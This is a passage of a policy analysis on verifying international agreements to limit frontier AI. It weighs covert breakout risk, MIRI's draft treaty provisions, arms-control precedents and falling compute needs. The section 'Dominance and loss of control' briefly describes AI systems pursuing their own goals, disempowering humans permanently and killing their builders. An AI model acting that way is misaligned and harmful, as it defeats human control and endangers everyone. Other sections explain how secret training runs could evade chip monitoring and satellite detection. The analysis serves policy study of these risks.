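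Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

That matters because the leading countries are currently close together. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a result cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). At recent rates of progress, a seven-month lead is modest. But if the leader's progress sped up threefold, a rival seven months behind would trail by the equivalent of 21 months of progress at the recent rate, and if it sped up tenfold, by nearly six years.

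The first stage of the process is under way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that fully automated research is coming. In 2026 a forecaster at the AI Futures Project brought forward their median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, and a colleague made a similar change. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder would remove a large part of the human work, but it would not complete the feedback loop, because research also involves choosing and interpreting experiments.

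Other technologies could then speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even without the software feedback loop or further growth in computing power. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal about ten years of ordinary progress, in weapons as well as medicine.

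### The case that rivals could recover

A violator that overtakes its rivals may not stay ahead. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Once it takes the lead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never finds out, the follower overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still gets to AI that surpasses top human experts first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the model assumes, rather than derives, that overtaking is decisive. The assumption makes sense only if the follower can use a temporary lead to gain something permanent.

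These considerations are much less reassuring if the leader cheats, because the leader does not depend on its rival's ideas and has more chips to begin with. The probability that a breakout would be decisive therefore depends a good deal on who breaks out. Anthropic, an AI developer that is urging tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, believes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Even this claim is weaker than saying that China could never recover.

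Physical bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. Forethought's forecast covers only software. Its model holds computing power constant and treats progress as the product of two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. AI can multiply the labour, but a secret project would be short of chips for experiments. Even if the project succeeded, the violator would still need factories, materials and tests to turn its designs into military power, and much of that activity would be visible from outside.

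Nuclear deterrence would also make it hard for a violator to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. A country that can destroy its enemy's cities after absorbing an attack does not need to match its enemy's technology. To dominate it, the violator would have to find and destroy its nuclear forces, stop them from launching, or gain control by means that never provoked their use. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. OpenAI, in a paper on AI and international security, suggests that the beginning of the Cold War may be the closest historical analogy to the present, and notes that the world came through that war with harrowing close calls and a great deal of luck.

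But AI might weaken deterrence. If it made missile submarines easy to find, for example, a country could lose their protection even with all its weapons intact. Scher and colleagues count capabilities that undermine deterrence and encourage first strikes among the large-scale risks of AI. A government that saw its deterrent weakening might attack while it still could. The breakout could then cause an irreversible loss, even though it would not give the violator lasting dominance.

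Rivals could also try to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects involved, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. Scher treats destroying AI infrastructure as a last resort and cites precedents from Iran's nuclear programme, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges and the American and Israeli airstrikes of 2025.

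Sabotage is a plausible response to a large, visible project, but it does little against a covert breakout, because nobody can disable a project they have not found. The option of sabotage makes early detection more valuable but cannot replace it. Some of that detection could come from outside the agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. If they succeed, a lax agreement would be less dangerous than its terms alone would make it.

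On this evidence, a lagging state with a small stock of hidden chips looks unlikely to achieve a decisive breakout. A leading state that secretly resumed work on a large scale is a more serious concern, particularly if AI research accelerates as much as Forethought expects. But that state would still have to find a way around nuclear deterrence before its rivals caught up.

### Dominance and loss of control

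Scher and colleagues worry more about an outcome in which nobody wins than about a violator winning. They argue that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that might follow if AI remains a tool, including wars and extreme concentrations of power. They see a greater and more irreversible danger in AI systems that pursue their own goals and become able to disempower humans permanently. How likely this is remains disputed, but people outside MIRI share the concern. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

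Loss of control would harm the cheater along with everyone else. Scher contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its builder too. A government that understood this would have less reason to cheat.

In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a successful breakout is worth 5(1 − r) − 0.8 to the violator, where r is the probability that it ends in catastrophe. Gan sets r at 0.2, which gives the 3.2 mentioned earlier. Complying is worth 2.5, so a government that put r above 0.34 would comply even without monitoring.

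Whether fear of losing control deters a government from cheating depends on its own estimate of the risk, so the government most likely to cheat is the one with the lowest estimate. If the danger is real, that government is also the most mistaken about it. The same fear may also lead the parties to agree on a lower limit, and a state might then judge that going slightly beyond it was safe enough. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter points out that refusing to run a superintelligence when a rival could secretly be running one takes much more conviction than joining a mutual ban. Shared fear reduces the temptation to cheat, but verification is still necessary.

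Loss of control also requires fewer steps, because the violator only has to build a system it cannot control. It does not have to outpace its rivals or overcome their nuclear forces. The arguments from deterrence and diffusion are much weaker here, since an AI system has no cities to protect and a rival that catches up may only create a second uncontrolled system.

Rivals can threaten to resume their own programmes if a state seeks dominance, but if the main danger is loss of control, carrying out that threat makes matters worse. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, while keeping the pause for three years carries a 2.3 per cent risk. Given these risks, a leader that discovered a breakout early would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety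 research. Until then, the parties would need some way to stop the violator's project directly.

### The chain in the worked example

In the two-period example, q is the chance that a breakout succeeds, meaning that a state starts a project, escapes notice for long enough, and reaches the forbidden capability. p is the chance that a breakout would be decisive, meaning that the capability either gives an overwhelming advantage or escapes human control, and that every response then fails.

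The following numbers are also invented to illustrate the logic. Suppose the chance that a state starts a project is 0.5, the chance that the project then escapes notice is 0.8, and the chance that it then reaches the capability is 0.5. Multiplying these gives q = 0.2. If there is a 0.25 chance that the capability is overwhelming or uncontrollable, and a 0.4 chance that all responses then fail, p = 0.1. The expected loss from a lax first period is then 20, as before.

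Halving any one of the five numbers halves that loss and roughly halves the highest cost at which a strict start is worthwhile. That cost falls from 19.6 to 9.9 if the parties can tighten later, and from 32.7 to about 17 if they cannot. Doubting that a breakout would be decisive is therefore about as good a reason to accept a laxer start as doubting that it would stay secret.

Multiplying p by q is correct only if the two are independent, and they probably aren't. Rapid automation of AI research would help a secret project finish before anyone noticed, and would also make its lead harder to reverse. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with p = 0.18 and q = 0.36 under fast progress, and p = 0.02 and q = 0.04 under slow progress. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.2, but the expected loss in the first period rises from 20 to 32.8. Fear of losing control could have the opposite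 effect, if governments cheat least when a breakout would be most dangerous. Pairing p = 0.18 with q = 0.04, and p = 0.02 with q = 0.36, leaves the averages unchanged but lowers the expected loss to 7.2.

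## What a strict standard costs, and whether it can be loosened

Premise 3 of the irreversibility argument is that states can loosen a strict standard without suffering too much harm if the danger proves small. This requires that most of the harm stop when they loosen the standard, and that they be able to agree to loosen it. Both are doubtful for an AI agreement signed soon, and strict verification would probably be most burdensome in the first few years.

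### What strictness would demand today

In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed whether states could verify several kinds of AI agreement immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify that their partners were pooling resources for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which any limit on training depends on, but could do so after the five years. For AI-enabled weapons, verification would remain limited even then.

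A state can see from outside that its rival has a large data centre, but it cannot reliably tell which computations run there. The rival has to show this itself, and nobody has yet installed the equipment that would let it do so at scale without exposing its data. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification may turn out to be easier than they suppose. But they expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable unless governments find the political will to build a verification system.

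States that wanted a strict standard before then would need blunter methods. MIRI has published two versions of its draft agreement. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would give most of the work to a new international agency. The later one, by Scher and colleagues, relies more on the American and Chinese governments. Under Article VII of both, monitors could station inspectors in data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun declared workloads to check operators' descriptions of them. If the monitors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

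Scher and colleagues hope to keep most chips running. They point out, for example, that chips connected by slow cables can run an existing model but cannot train a new one with 2025 methods. But they think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring, so until the technology matures, the choice will likely be between permanent on-site monitoring and turning the chips off. They cite an estimate of two to five years for developing secure on-chip monitoring mechanisms. They think engineers could retrofit the chips in one to two years if monitors were already tracking them.

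Under the agreement, each state would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if monitors could not track their output.

### Costs that loosening would not recover

Secrets are the clearest example. In the later version of the draft, anyone planning a training run large enough to need advance approval would have to report all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and the run could not start without their written approval. They could not remove data or storage devices, but they would learn how a rival trains its models.

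The agency in If Anyone Builds It would keep what it learned about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the later version, the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Each government would get better evidence of the other's compliance, but the permanent loss of secrecy would be larger.

Forgone benefits are harder to attribute to strict verification. Most would be lost to the limit on training, however strictly monitors verified it. Strict verification adds the loss of permitted work that stops because nobody can verify it. Some of that loss is permanent, because an AI chip typically has a useful life of only a few years. If its owner switches it off for five years while engineers develop a way to monitor it, the chip will be obsolete by the time the rules are loosened. The later draft lets the technical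 body approve exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, but these exceptions apply to the limits on training, so monitors would still have to know what the chips were doing.

A false alarm could do worse damage, because it could lead to an airstrike, and deaths can't be reversed the way sanctions can. Under Article II of the draft, the parties would presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence. Article XII would let a state with credible evidence of such a project take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, the state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties would agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation, and the Executive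 Council, the agreement's governing body, would review afterwards whether it had been necessary.

MIRI's proposal includes some checks on escalation. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and the Executive Council could order an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. In the earlier version, a majority of the 15-member council could approve an inspection. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China and must approve inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Its rival would then have to decide whether to use force based on weaker evidence.

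Strictness can increase or reduce this danger, depending on which part of the standard is strict. Monitors who treat fainter signals as suspicious will raise more false alarms, but monitors with better access can clear more innocent sites. The most dangerous regime would combine a low threshold for suspicion with inspections that the suspect could veto.

### Who could loosen the rules

Under both versions of the draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This emergency procedure suits tightening much better than loosening, because keeping an overly strict rule for another month will rarely pose a security risk.

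Loosening the standard would therefore require the ordinary procedure. In the earlier version, the council would spend 24 hours seeking consensus on a technical change, then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough. Changing the purpose of an article would require an amendment, which any party to the treaty could block.

In the later version, the technical body could change verification methods, but the United States or China could veto the change. Amendments would need only the consensus of the Executive Council, and other countries could only make recommendations. This makes technical changes harder and amendments easier than in the earlier version. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it would be equally effective at blocking a relaxation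 that the evidence supported.

Political scientists use the term veto player for anyone whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. In general, the more veto players there are and the more their aims differ, the fewer changes they will all prefer to the existing rules. Suppose, for illustration, that two governments each have an 80 per cent chance of accepting a justified loosening, and that they decide independently. The chance that both accept is 64 per cent. If the earlier treaty had 100 parties, each independently 99 per cent likely to let an amendment through, the amendment would have only a 37 per cent chance of passing. Real governments would see much of the same evidence, so their decisions would be less independent and agreement somewhat more likely than these figures suggest.

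Their interests would differ, though. A government that learned more from inspections than it gave away might want to keep them after the original reason for them had gone. So might a lagging state, if heavy monitoring slowed the leader more than it slowed that state. A government that cared little about the question could still withhold its consent until it got a concession on trade or another issue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects private interests to push both for and against relaxing the limits. Companies with a stake in AI would try to satisfy any condition for relaxing them, whether or not doing so made AI safer, while others might spend money to keep the restrictions even after safe development had become possible.

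A state that could not persuade the others to loosen the standard would find it hard to leave the agreement. Article XV of MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After that, it would still be exposed to protective actions. MIRI wants these barriers because one withdrawal could set off a race, but they also mean that a single government cannot count on reversing its decision to start with a strict standard.

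### The burden of proof

When loosening requires consensus, the strict standard stays in place until every party with a veto is convinced that a laxer one would be safe. A clean inspection record would not be enough, because it could mean either that nobody wanted to cheat or that the inspections deterred cheating, which would be a reason to keep them. The parties would need the kind of evidence described in premise 2, about how much harm a covert breakout could do, and they would have to agree on what it meant.

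Treaties offer little guidance on loosening a strict standard. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reviews agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. The paper recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

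An advantage of a fixed period is that everyone can tell when it is over. If the strict rules expired unless the parties renewed them, those who wanted to keep them would also have to argue for them. But the date would be arbitrary. AI developers who expected the rules to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand, and every interested party would know when to lobby. A panel of experts could judge the evidence more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the panel and resent being bound by its decision.

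Supporters of a controlled build-up, in which AI development continues slowly under international supervision, complain that MIRI's plan provides no way to end its restrictions. The plan's defenders reply that the governing body can change the rules once developers make a credible case that their systems are safe, and that nobody yet knows enough to write more exact conditions. Scher and colleagues do suggest some conditions, including a record over several years of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. The critics' stronger objection is that MIRI would restrict a good deal of AI research, which they fear would delay the safety work needed to justify lifting the restrictions.

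This dispute is mostly about when to raise the limit, which is a different decision from loosening verification and may conflict with it. States that raised the limit because they had become better at making AI safe might need stricter verification than before, since they would also have to monitor how people used the more powerful models. The suggested exit conditions do not cover the case that matters for the irreversibility argument, in which the parties learn that a covert breakout would do little harm and can therefore loosen verification.

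### How inspection rules have ended in practice

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how states can agree in advance to loosen verification. The United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles but allowed inspections for only 13 years. At a monitored missile plant, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001 without anyone having to prove they were no longer necessary, while the ban remained.

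In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Continuing the inspections might not have exposed the missile, because they covered declared sites and a new missile could have been developed elsewhere. The case shows that an expiry date can loosen a strict standard, but also that the loosening may happen regardless of what the other side does later.

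START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had some of the most intrusive verification rules of its time. It led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years and required each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted in test flights. Its replacement, New START, was lighter in several respects. It allowed at most 18 inspections a year, limited the exchange of flight data to five launches a year and dropped permanent monitoring at missile plants, though it also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifying number. This is good evidence that rivals can loosen strict verification after gaining experience with it.

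However, they did so by replacing START I rather than amending it. START I expired in December 2009, and New START took effect only in February 2011, after the US Senate had approved it by the necessary two-thirds majority. For 14 months, neither country had treaty rights to inspect the other's weapons. Legislatures can also block changes, and a regime that loosens by expiring and being replaced may leave a gap. A gap of that length was tolerable for nuclear arsenals, which are large and change slowly, but an AI training run could begin and end within it.

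The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers, included a schedule for loosening its terms. The main limits on enriching uranium were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, and some special monitoring of centrifuge production and uranium supplies after 20 to 25 years. President Trump cited these expiry dates as one reason for taking the United States out of the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step and, in 2021, stopped the additional monitoring. The promise to loosen the terms helped make strict inspection acceptable to Iran, but it also gave opponents in Washington a reason to abandon the agreement.

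The United States and Russia did not make a considered decision to loosen verification under New START either. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification ended because relations had broken down, when both governments had more reason to watch each other.

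The best precedent for loosening a standard in response to evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Once the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce routine inspections at declared sites. But the state must first grant the agency wider access, and the agency is a permanent inspectorate that does not need a rival state's consent for each reduction. MIRI's earlier version is closer to this model than its later one, in which the United States and China would each have a veto.

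These cases are too few to estimate a probability from, but they suggest that strict rules rarely last forever and often end for reasons that have little to do with whether the danger has passed.

### The chance of loosening in the worked example

The two-period example assumed that parties who learned that breakouts were harmless would always loosen the standard. Now let r be the probability that they do. As before, the numbers are invented, use arbitrary units, and serve only to illustrate the logic.

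When loosening was certain, a strict start had an expected cost of c(1 + p), with p = 0.1. The parties now also pay c in the second period if breakouts prove harmless but they fail to loosen, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). Their expected cost is c[1 + p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]. A lax start that forecloses strictness still causes an expected loss of 36, so starting strict is better when

c < 36/(1 + p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

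If the parties can still tighten the standard after a lax start, the loss from that start is 20 + 0.08c, so the threshold is lower.

| Chance of loosening when it is safe (r) | Highest c if a lax start forecloses strictness | Highest c if the parties can still tighten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 18 | 10.4 |

With r = 0 under foreclosure, the parties cannot act on good news, so the threshold is the same as for parties that learn nothing. At c = 25, a strict start under foreclosure was clearly better when loosening was certain, but when loosening is uncertain, it is better only if r is above 0.62.

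Better equipment could partly make up for a low r by letting the parties meet the same standard at lower cost. If the cost of strictness halves in the second period, then under foreclosure a strict start is worthwhile up to a first-period cost of 28.2 instead of 23.2 at r = 0.5, and 24 instead of 18 at r = 0.

The parties could also raise r directly, by allowing a majority to loosen the rules or by setting an expiry date. But this would also raise w, the chance that strict verification ends when the danger is real. If that happens, the parties avoid c in the second period but face an expected loss of qL = 200.

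Suppose a difficult procedure loosens the standard half the time when it should and never when it should not (r = 0.5, w = 0), while an easy one always loosens it when it should (r = 1) but sometimes also when it should not. If c = 20, the easy procedure is better as long as w is below 0.5. If c = 10, it is better only if w is below about 0.24. The lower the cost of strict verification, the less reason the parties have to risk ending it by mistake. Both limits on w would be lower if a missed renewal ended the whole agreement, as happened when New START expired, because the limit on training would then disappear along with the inspections.

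## Whether a lax standard can be tightened in time

The case for starting strict depends largely on whether states can tighten a lax standard later. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a strict start is worth a cost of up to 32.7 per period if the parties can never tighten a lax standard, but only 19.6 if they can. Arms control offers some evidence on whether they can, because governments have several times found a treaty's verification too weak and tried to strengthen it.

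### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. Until the 1990s, these checks, known as safeguards, mostly consisted of inspectors visiting the places where a state had declared nuclear material and checking that none was missing. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it almost never did.

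After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which was a party to the treaty. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, describes undeclared facilities around the country, including some at the Tuwaitha research centre, close to a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. Iraq had experimented with three methods of enriching uranium. None had yet produced material for a weapon, but David Kay, a senior IAEA inspector, testified that before the war Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months from having enough. Earlier estimates had been four or five years at the earliest. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed, the main weakness was in the safeguards system itself, not in how inspectors had applied it.

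According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency tightened the system in two stages. Its existing authority already covered some new measures, such as using satellite images and taking environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, for states to add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including every building on a nuclear site and any factory that makes key parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors can then check whether the declaration is complete as well as correct, and under these rules they could have entered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha.

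The negotiations nearly stalled when Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which all had large civilian nuclear industries, opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft. They thought it unfair that the measures would not apply to the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply them at home as fully as the treaty's special treatment of nuclear-armed states allowed. To protect commercial secrets, the drafters also let states cover equipment and switch off computers during a visit, as long as inspectors could still satisfy themselves that no undeclared nuclear activity was taking place there.

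The protocol's text was approved six years after the discovery in Iraq, and each state could then decide whether to accept it. The IAEA reports that the protocol was in force in 144 states by June 2025. At the end of 2024, 47 states had ordinary safeguards but no protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Hirsch concludes that the protocol makes a secret programme more expensive and much more likely to be caught, but does not rule one out.

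### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each would check the other mainly by recording its underground explosions on distant seismometers. Neither country ratified the treaty at the time, though both said they would respect the limit.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the yield limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on American tests gave yields for Soviet explosions that were too high. The administration wanted to measure yields on site instead, with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and the speed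 of the crushing indicates the yield.

The two governments settled the matter by measuring together in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiments, in which each let the other's scientists bring their instruments to one of its tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments' success with leading to ratification. A new protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to measure the other's larger explosions at the test site, use seismic stations on the other's territory and carry out on-site inspections. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* records that the US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

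By then the limit hardly mattered, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier and the United States would stop testing in 1992. The parties had taken sixteen years to agree on strict verification. They could tolerate the delay because neither side would have gained much from testing at 170 kilotons instead of 150.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

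The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that concealed a growing weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

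Later that year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological facilities, but the visits petered out within a few years in disputes over access. The convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept routine visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would endanger the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories without catching a determined cheat. Other governments saw little point in continuing without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

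### Why two regimes recovered and one did not

Discovering a violation was not enough to get a lax standard tightened. The Soviet biological programme was far larger than Iraq's nuclear one, but its exposure led to no lasting change.

Part of the explanation is that nuclear weapons work is physically easier to detect than biological weapons work. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a swab, and seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Biological weapons can be made in the same fermenters as vaccines, and operators can clean a plant before inspectors arrive. The American objection in 2001 was self-interested, but these difficulties gave it some basis.

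The IAEA also had inspectors, laboratories and barely used legal powers, so it could improve safeguards for several years before any state signed a new agreement. The biological convention had no such organisation, and its members would have had to create one. American policy differed too. The United States pushed for the Additional Protocol and agreed to accept a version of it, but rejected the biological protocol.

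These explanations all predict the same outcomes, so three cases cannot show which mattered most. The Additional Protocol is the most encouraging case but a poor guide to an agreement between the United States and China, because most of its burden falls on states without nuclear weapons. The test ban is a closer political match because two rivals had to accept the same intrusion, but tightening it took sixteen years.

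None of these violations, real or alleged, gave anyone a decisive advantage. Iraq had no bomb, and a few crude ones would not have let it dominate the United States. The Soviet Union made biological weapons for nearly two decades, but other states kept their nuclear deterrents. In every case, the victims could still demand a stricter standard. The cases are therefore evidence about foreclosure. They suggest that a lax regime can often be repaired, slowly, if no violation is disastrous in the meantime, but they don't show what happens after a decisive breakout.

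The discovery in Iraq also depended on luck. Inspectors got unrestricted access because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war. If Iraq had waited another 18 months to invade, the IAEA might have learned from a nuclear test that its standard was too lax.

### How quickly a training run becomes easier to hide

A uranium enrichment plant that was visible in 1991 would still have been visible in 1997, when the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. Secret training runs may become harder to find over a similar period. As developers improve their algorithms and data, they need less computation to reach a given level of capability, and so fewer chips, less electricity and a smaller building.

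MIRI based its case for low FLOP thresholds partly on an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A later estimate puts the fall at about sixfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then measured how much capability rises with computation in three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods at different sizes. Multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added roughly 0.168 points. Among frontier models, better methods alone were adding about 0.297 points a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with the computation divided by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

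The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families give different values for the effect of computation. Plausible values range from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. Ho and colleagues also assume that the rate is the same for small and large runs, but they lacked the data to test this. Using only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, they got a central estimate of about ninefold.

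If the computation needed for a run falls by a factor of r each year, a run that takes N chips today will take N/r^t chips of the same kind after t years, assuming it lasts equally long. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over three years | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 370 |
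| 6-fold | 216-fold | 46 |
| 9-fold | 729-fold | 14 |

The 370 chips would draw around 370 kilowatts and the 46 chips around 46 kilowatts, compared with 10 megawatts for the original site. In the last row, the violator would need fewer than 16 chips, the number at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft.

Whether 10,000 chips is the right starting point depends on how much computation a dangerous capability takes. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures suggesting that it may take less than outsiders had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) discusses how AI laboratories could slow their progress together. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took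 far less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

At the rate per chip that MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. A data centre that satellites could only just find may therefore already be able to train some models at or near the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need less than MIRI's 10^24 limit in about two and a half years, instead of a little over four at the threefold rate.

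*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. The post points out that the AI Futures Project's plan would publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the models and that the strongest ones may have used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if this guess is right, a threefold yearly fall would cancel the difference in a year.

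One better reason for caution is that the final training run uses only part of a developer's computing power. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. A secret project that could not copy its methods from someone else would need many more chips than its final run requires. Another reason is that the capability the parties fear may lie well beyond today's models. If it would take 10^28 FLOP now, a violator would need a million chips for four months. After three years, the violator would still need about 37,000 chips at the threefold rate, but only about 4,600 at the sixfold rate. Satellites would probably find a site with 37,000 chips but could miss one with 4,600.

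An agreement could also slow the fall itself. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms for this reason, and fewer large experiments would probably mean fewer discoveries. But an agreement that covered only training runs would not restrict that research. Tightening it later could slow further discoveries, but people would still know the methods already in circulation.

### Chips that nobody has counted

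A violator also needs chips that monitors are not watching. The AI Futures Project expects that states could trace 98.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Going by the total in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rest would equal about 300,000 H100s, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. Under a lax standard that did not require owners to register their chips, the untraced share would be larger and would probably grow with each year's sales. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states wait for an agreement, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that the supply chain will have fewer bottlenecks where they can be counted.

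Nuclear inspectors know how hard it is to work out how much material a country has once they have lost track of it. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to ABC 17 News. Before the 2026 war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. In June 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Iran had not told the agency how much of this uranium had survived the American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. An interim peace accord was supposed to let inspectors back in, but the two sides disagreed about whether it did so immediately. The inspectors planned to begin by checking whether their old seals were intact.

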